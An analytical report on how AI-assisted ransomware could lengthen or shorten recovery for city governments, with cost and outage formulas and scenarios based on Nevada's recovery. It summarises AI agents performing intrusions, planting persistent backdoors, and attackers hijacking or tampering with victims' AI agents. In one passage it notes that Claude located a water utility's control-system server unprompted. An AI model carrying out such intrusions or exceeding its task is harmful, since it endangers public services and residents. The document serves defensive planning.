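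AI can still make cities much less safe, because many cities that would be easy to attack have not been attacked. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a large share of them surely have a weak password or an outdated server somewhere. Yet Comparitech's figures imply only about 58 attacks on American government bodies in the first half of 2026. Even if the true number is several times higher, attackers are leaving most of the vulnerable places alone. One likely reason is that they have limited time, and AI lets them attack more places in the same time. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

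A simple calculation shows which cities this would affect. Let s be the chance that a break-in succeeds, q the chance that the victim then pays, R the ransom and c the cost of the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile for a criminal if

sqR > c.

If one attempt in ten succeeds and 30% of victims pay, an attempt that takes $1,750 of an expert's time, the low end of Bowley's estimate, breaks even at a ransom of about $58,000. An attempt that costs $168 breaks even at $5,600. The median demand on government bodies in early 2026 was $100,000, so attacks on places that could pay that much were already worthwhile. Cheaper labour mainly makes it worthwhile to attack small towns that could pay only a few thousand dollars, and these towns often have one technician or none.

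The numbers are only illustrative. Criminals don't pay British consultants' rates, and according to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Somebody also has to negotiate with each victim. If these jobs take more time than the break-in, cheaper break-ins would raise the number of attacks much less than calculated. Gangs might also spend the time they save attacking richer companies.

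The sceptics' best point is that basic precautions still work, but small cities are less able to take them than large companies. Switzerland responded to its first cases by urging organisations to update internet-facing systems within 24 hours, which a city can't do if its only technician is on holiday. Noisy attacks are easy to detect only if somebody is watching for them, and one of the two organisations CISA tested noticed nothing.

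It's too early to settle the dispute by counting attacks. In September, Martin reported that officials had not seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software flaws that companies were fixing. By 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it gave no figure, and some of these attackers might have used older methods without AI. Comparitech's latest quarterly count stops at the end of September, so its figures for October to December will be the first that could show much of an effect on governments.

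## How AI-enabled attacks would change recovery times

Nobody seems to have published recovery times for AI-enabled attacks on cities, but the record of ordinary ransomware attacks is good enough to estimate them roughly.

### The parts of an outage

Let O be the length of a service's outage in days. Then

O ≤ E + W + R + C,

where E is containment and eradication, W is waiting for outside help, R is rebuilding and C is checking. The sum is an upper bound because the steps overlap. Technicians can rebuild one server while investigators are still examining another. If all four have to finish before the service returns, the longest of them is a lower bound. The backlog comes afterwards and isn't part of O.

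AI could push each part in either direction.

| Part | What could lengthen it | What could shorten it | What AI probably can't change much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and eradication | Faster spread, more hidden ways back in | Earlier detection, faster forensics | Deciding which services to shut down |
| Waiting for help | More victims at the same time | Teams that finish each job sooner | Travel, limits on staff hours |
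| Rebuilding | More encrypted machines, fewer usable backups | Faster repair and replacement of software | Resetting passwords in person, collecting devices |
| Checking | More doubt about data and control systems | Automated tests and comparisons | Plant tests, partners' approval |
| Backlog | A longer outage before it | Faster entry of paper records | Court hearings, inspections |

### Less warning and fewer backups

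Saint Paul had three days between its first alert and the attempt to encrypt its servers. An AI-enabled attack might leave only hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack on a company in which AI agents broke in, stole administrator credentials and took over cloud accounts in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so the comparison may overstate the difference, but the attacker also described using AI during the ransom negotiations.

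Attacks were already getting faster for reasons other than AI. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly, it seems, because the groups now work together directly. *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the security company ReliaQuest's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 34 minutes to spread beyond their first foothold, and four minutes in the fastest case. ReliaQuest attributes this speed to both AI and ordinary automation, so its figures can't show how much AI contributed.

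A city with less warning has more encrypted machines by the time somebody disconnects the network, so rebuilding takes longer. But a fast attack can make the investigation easier. If investigators establish that the intruder arrived ten hours before the encryption, the previous day's backup should be clean. In Nevada, where the intruder had been inside for 102 days, even a backup from July was suspect.

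With AI, attackers may also destroy backups more thoroughly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes gangs that find a victim's backups, delete them, and attack the identity system and the software that runs virtual servers. An AI agent can easily search hundreds of machines for forgotten copies, which is tedious for a person. It can't erase a disk that is unplugged, though, and victims' backups seem to be surviving attacks. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier.

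A careless AI-enabled attack can be as hard to recover from as a thorough one. CyberScoop reported that in late June 2026 an AI agent carried out much of an extortion attack called JadePuffer, including the encryption and the ransom note. Researchers at the security company Sysdig called it the first case of its kind. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites an analyst who thought the human directing the agent was unskilled. The attacker had kept no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address, so a victim without backups couldn't have recovered its data by paying the ransom.

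### Hidden ways back in

A second rebuild could add more time than any other setback, and AI makes it easier for attackers to keep the access that could force one. In the attack Unit 42 investigated, the agents set up several overlapping ways back in, using login keys, cloud accounts, small cloud programs, and the systems that restart and build software. Unit 42 thinks AI makes it easier to maintain and test all of these at once.

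Suppose an intruder leaves k ways back in, and responders miss each one with probability m. If the misses are independent, the chance of overlooking at least one is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

If m is 5%, the chance of missing at least one hidden entrance is 5% when there is one, 23% when there are five and 64% when there are 20. Assuming independence probably makes the larger figures too high, because responders who find one entrance will look for others like it, and wiping a server removes every entrance on it. Still, a search thorough enough for a typical human intruder might not be enough for an AI-enabled attack that leaves many entrances.

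Some of an intruder's ways back in survive a normal clean-up. Mandiant has found intruders hiding in the software that runs virtual servers, where rebuilding a server doesn't remove them. The attacker in Unit 42's case also tried to plant backdoors in the files that define how the company's cloud systems are set up. A rule against unapproved changes to the files blocked the attempt. Had it worked, the company could have reinstalled the intruder's access every time it rebuilt from those files. Mandiant recommends rebuilding in an isolated environment, so that staff can clean and test each system before it connects to the old network.

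An intruder can also increase the number of systems that need cleaning. In the attack on British schools that Baciu analysed, the attacker linked several schools' separate account directories so that accounts from one school could log in at another. Such a link leaves responders with several compromised identity systems instead of one. Baciu thinks an AI model suits the fiddly work of linking directories, in which each error message indicates what to correct next.

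### Queues and control systems

Cheaper attacks could mean more victims in the same week. In the queue calculation for 40 cities and ten teams, the last group waited 51 days for a team. Such a queue is the only way outages could get longer without the attack on any one city being worse than before.

An attack that reaches control systems mainly adds to the time spent on checking. Claude singled out the server between the office and control systems at Monterrey's water utility without being asked to look for one, so intruders who know nothing about pumps may now reach control systems more often. A utility can often keep the water running by hand, but before it reconnects the automation it has to establish that nobody has changed an alarm or a pressure setting. Chiu recommends doing this in stages, with tests on an isolated network, approval from the operators and a limited reconnection under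 observation. If the attacker has broken a pump, waiting for a replacement may take longer than everything else in the formula.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI too, and some reported gains are large. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a research survey, describes a tool called Nissist that helps engineers deal with faults in cloud services. In user tests, it cut the time to bring an incident under control by about 99% for simple cases and 95% for hard ones. Those incidents occurred at a large cloud provider with good documentation, so a city whose only network diagram is on an encrypted server would probably gain less.

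Containment could benefit most from automation. Unit 42 recommends software that revokes credentials, ends login sessions and isolates accounts simultaneously, because an agent can exploit whichever one a technician leaves until last. AI agents can also be easier to detect than careful human attackers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests placing decoys throughout a network because a fast, indiscriminate agent is likely to touch one.

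AI can help find and fix the flaws that intruders use. In a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, the finalists' AI systems together found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the same figures but wrongly credits them to a single system. Patching mainly prevents attacks, and it shortens a recovery only when a city must fix the flaw the intruder used before it can safely reconnect.

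The evidence that AI speeds up forensics is promising but thin. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that AI cut the reconstruction of an intrusion from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable human-only investigation to measure this against. Even if AI does save time, services might not come back sooner. Mandiant's two-week investigation in Nevada ran alongside the rebuild, so finishing it in a day would have sped up recovery only where technicians were waiting for its results.

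AI can also plan the response. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a small model whose plans gave recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of much larger models. Such percentages may not mean the same reduction in days. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which reports a similar experiment, defines recovery time as the number of actions needed, so resetting one password and rebuilding a database could each count as one action.

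AI's ability to rebuild software may eventually matter more to cities with old systems than the other changes discussed here. Saint Paul permanently lost many applications that were too old to restore. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions research on using AI to rewrite large programs to make them more secure. A city could use the same ability to replace a permit program it can't restore, if it still had the data and someone who knew the rules for calculating fees.

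Cities may not keep up with attackers who use AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against one another in contests where each side had to attack and defend, and found no significant difference between attack and defence when defenders also had to keep their services running. Unlike the contestants, cities may have to wait for a supplier to test a patch or a council to approve a contract. Britain's NCSC thinks AI can be a net benefit if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A town with one technician is unlikely to adopt it that fast without help.

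### Work that stays slow

Much of a recovery has to be done in person. Software might have shortened the planning for Saint Paul's in-person password resets, but employees would still have had to show up. Technicians also have to get hold of every laptop and fire-engine computer, and water operators have to run a pump to see whether it responds correctly.

An AI system might take only seconds to recommend reconnecting a dispatch centre, but the decision would still be hard to speed up because a manager has to accept the risk. Kott and Linkov argued in 2021 that vehicles and weapons would need autonomous agents to recover from attacks in seconds, and that people would need a way to measure how far to trust those agents. A city can wait longer than a missile defence system can, so it has less reason to skip the human decision.

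Slow work limits the total gain. If AI speeds up a share a of a recovery by a factor of k, an outage of T days becomes

T(1 − a + a/k) days.

Nevada's recovery took 28 days. If AI could have done half of that work ten times faster, the recovery would have taken about 15 days, or about 22 if it could have done only a quarter. Even if AI had done half the work instantly, the rest would still have taken 14 days. These shares are guesses, since no government has published how its recovery time divides between computer work and everything else.

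### Three scenarios from Nevada's 28 days

Nevada had several advantages that an AI-enabled attack could remove. It recovered about 90% of its affected data despite the attack on its backups, it apparently had no reinfection, and its contractors started "within hours rather than weeks", according to the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026).

A plausible starting split of the 28 days for the scenarios is 4 days for containment and eradication, 1 day of waiting, 16 days of rebuilding and 7 days of checking. The state had a recovery plan by about day 4, which supports the first figure. It built checks into every stage, so the division between rebuilding and checking is mostly arbitrary.

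**If backups are unrecoverable**, staff would have to piece records together from other agencies, paper and old email, which might take three to six times as long as recovering the data did before. If that recovery took 10 of the 16 rebuilding days, alongside other work, rebuilding would now last 30 to 60 days. If checking takes between 7 days, as before, and 14, because reconstructed records contain more mistakes, the whole outage would last 42 to 79 days. Services that depend on irreplaceable records might never fully return.

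The estimate for one reinfection assumes that responders discover the intruder's return between day 10 and day 28, spend 2 to 5 more days investigating, and repeat between half and all of the work done so far. The best case adds 7 days and the worst adds 33, so the final return to service comes after 35 to 61 days. The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because staff would have a tested procedure the second time. Residents would also have had some services in the meantime.

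If responders had arrived 14 to 51 days later than they did, and the state's own staff had meanwhile worked at between zero and half the pace they would manage with help, the outage would have lasted 35 to 79 days. A 14-day delay at half pace adds 7 days, and a 51-day delay with no progress adds 51.

| Scenario | Extra days | Total outage |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's actual recovery | 0 | 28 days |
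| Backups unrecoverable | 14 to 51 | 42 to 79 days |
| One reinfection | 7 to 33 | 35 to 61 days |
| Long wait for responders | 7 to 51 | 35 to 79 days |
| All three, simply added | 28 to 135 | 56 to 163 days |

The last row is only a rough guide. The total would be shorter if staff searched for surviving data while they waited for help, and longer if a reinfection late in an extended rebuild wasted more work.

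The backlog would grow with the length of the outage. An office that handles half its normal volume by hand during an outage, then works 25% faster than usual once systems return, needs 56 days to catch up after a 28-day outage and 158 days after a 79-day one.

All of these setbacks can happen without AI. Colorado's transport department was reinfected in 2018, and Mission, Texas, lost its backups in 2025. Even the longest total here is within the range of past recoveries, since Middletown sent no water bills for 152 days and some of Hackney's services were out for more than a year. AI could make such long recoveries more common without making any of them longer than the worst so far.

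Defenders' AI could offset some of the delay. If it did half the work ten times faster, a recovery without backups would take 23 to 43 days instead of 42 to 79. It would help a city much less if the delay came from waiting for people to arrive.

### More attacks or longer outages?

The evidence fits two predictions about AI-enabled attacks. In the first, AI mostly increases the number of attacks, and each recovery takes about as long as before because people still do the slow parts. In the second, most recoveries change little, but the worst take longer because attackers destroy more backups and leave themselves more ways back in.

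So far, more evidence supports the view that AI mainly multiplies attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has mostly sped up or scaled existing methods, although its effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. Baciu found nothing new in the tools used against the British schools. The SANS Institute describes a debrief after an AI-driven attack, where responders were asked whether their response had been "just the standard playbook, faster" and mostly said yes.

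The case that AI-enabled attacks will cause longer outages depends heavily on a few incidents at companies, described by firms that sell protection. Average recovery times don't support it yet. Sophos put the average at five weeks in its 2024 survey and at three weeks in both 2025 and 2026. But interviews for the 2026 survey ended in March, before stronger models came out that spring and before ARTEX was released, so the survey wouldn't show any change since then.

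An average recovery time could also fail to show an increase in very long outages. Sophos' figures imply a mean of about 19 days if each victim recovered near the middle of its reported range, with 3% of victims taking more than three months. Doubling the number of attacks, with the same mix of recovery times, would double the number of outages longer than three months without changing the mean. If the share of those outages instead tripled to 9%, and the share lasting one to three months fell by the same amount, the mean would rise only to about 23 days and the median wouldn't change. Sophos describes American recoveries as falling into a fast group and a slow group, which is another reason to look at the slow group separately.

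More news stories about three-month outages would therefore fit either view. The share of victims with long outages would be more informative, but existing surveys are too small to estimate it for cities. Sophos' 2,158 victims come from 15 sectors, or about 144 each, so 3% of a sector is only about four victims. The share of attacks involving AI wouldn't help much either. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports such a figure, but an attack can be linked to AI just because a chatbot polished an email, which has no effect on the rebuild.

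A better test would look at cities that got help immediately. If AI only makes attacks more common, these cities should recover in about the same time as before, while cities that have to wait for responders take longer. If AI also makes individual attacks worse, even cities with immediate help should spend longer on eradication, rebuilding or checking. Researchers would need each city to record when responders arrived, whether its backups worked, whether it had to restart the rebuild and what evidence investigators found that the attackers used AI. States could collect this information through reporting laws like Minnesota's.

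### Automation that keeps running

An intruder who alters records or settings without encrypting anything may leave every system running. Recovery time is usually measured from when a service stops, so in such an attack the measurement might never start.

To recover from tampering, staff have to find the most recent version of the data and settings from before it began. They need to notice that something is wrong, work out when it started, and have a copy from before that date. They also have to decide which later changes were genuine and correct anything people did because of the false ones.

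A city's backups may not go back to before an intrusion began. Mandiant found that intruders using a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. After an intrusion that long, a city that kept monthly backups for a year might have none from before the intruders arrived. Skilled intruders also erase logs and disguise the dates on files. The BRICKSTORM cases mainly involved spying, so they are evidence of how long intruders can hide, but not of how often they alter anything.

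Restoring a clean old backup also erases the genuine changes made since. Suppose an office makes 200 genuine changes to its records every working day, and an intruder has been adding false ones for 393 days. Restoring a backup from before the intrusion would remove the false changes along with about 56,000 genuine ones. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each change against a letter or receipt, the work would take almost 4,700 hours, or about 12 weeks for ten full-time clerks. If the office had noticed after ten days, the same clerks could have finished in under two days.

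Checking a sample of records would be quicker than checking every one but might miss the tampering. If one record in 1,000 is false, clerks have to check about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one false one. Files restored after encryption are much easier to check, because a restored file usually either opens or doesn't, and software can test thousands in minutes.

When an attack alters records, a city has to check that a backup is clean by comparing it with evidence from outside the affected system. AI could speed up the comparison if the city has scanned its letters and receipts and stored the scans separately. If a benefit claim exists only in the database, the city has nothing to compare it with.

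Treatment plants have an advantage in detecting tampering because operators can take physical measurements. A water sample contains the same amount of chlorine whatever the control screen shows. Discovery can still be slow, as in Maroochy Shire, where pump faults went unexplained for weeks.

### When a city's AI agents have been altered

Recovery could be harder for cities that use AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as updating records or scheduling road crews, as well as answering questions. An intruder could change the agent's instructions, the documents it relies on, the model itself or the list of systems it may use. Any of these changes could alter the agent's decisions without producing an error message.

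No public account seems to describe attackers misusing a city's AI tools, but they have already misused companies' tools. In a case Unit 42 described, an attacker used stolen keys to run models on the victim's cloud account, which hid the activity among normal use and left the victim with the bill. Mandiant describes malware that looks for AI tools on a victim's computer and has them search for sensitive files. In both cases the attackers used the tools for their own purposes, and quietly changing an AI agent's decisions about residents would take a different kind of attack.

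Staff might be able to restore a compromised agent in a day or two by cancelling its credentials, reloading its original instructions and reconnecting it to clean documents, if they had kept copies of everything. Reviewing its past decisions would take much longer. One method is to give a clean agent the same cases and look for different decisions, but models don't always give the same answer twice. If two clean runs disagreed on 5% of cases, a review of 10,000 decisions would turn up about 500 differences even without tampering. Twenty decisions altered by an intruder would be hard to find among those differences, so someone would have to read the case files.

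Good records would reduce this work. Unit 42 recommends keeping an inventory of every model and connection, giving each one as little access as possible and logging its use. A city could also store the instructions and documents behind each decision. It could require a second person to approve any change to the agent's instructions, much like the rule that stopped the backdoors in Unit 42's case.

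The city would still need to do the agent's work while it investigated. Switching off a suspect agent is easy if clerks did the same job a year ago, but much harder if those clerks have left, as Colonial Pipeline found with its retired operators. A city without them might keep the agent running because it had no other way to provide the service.
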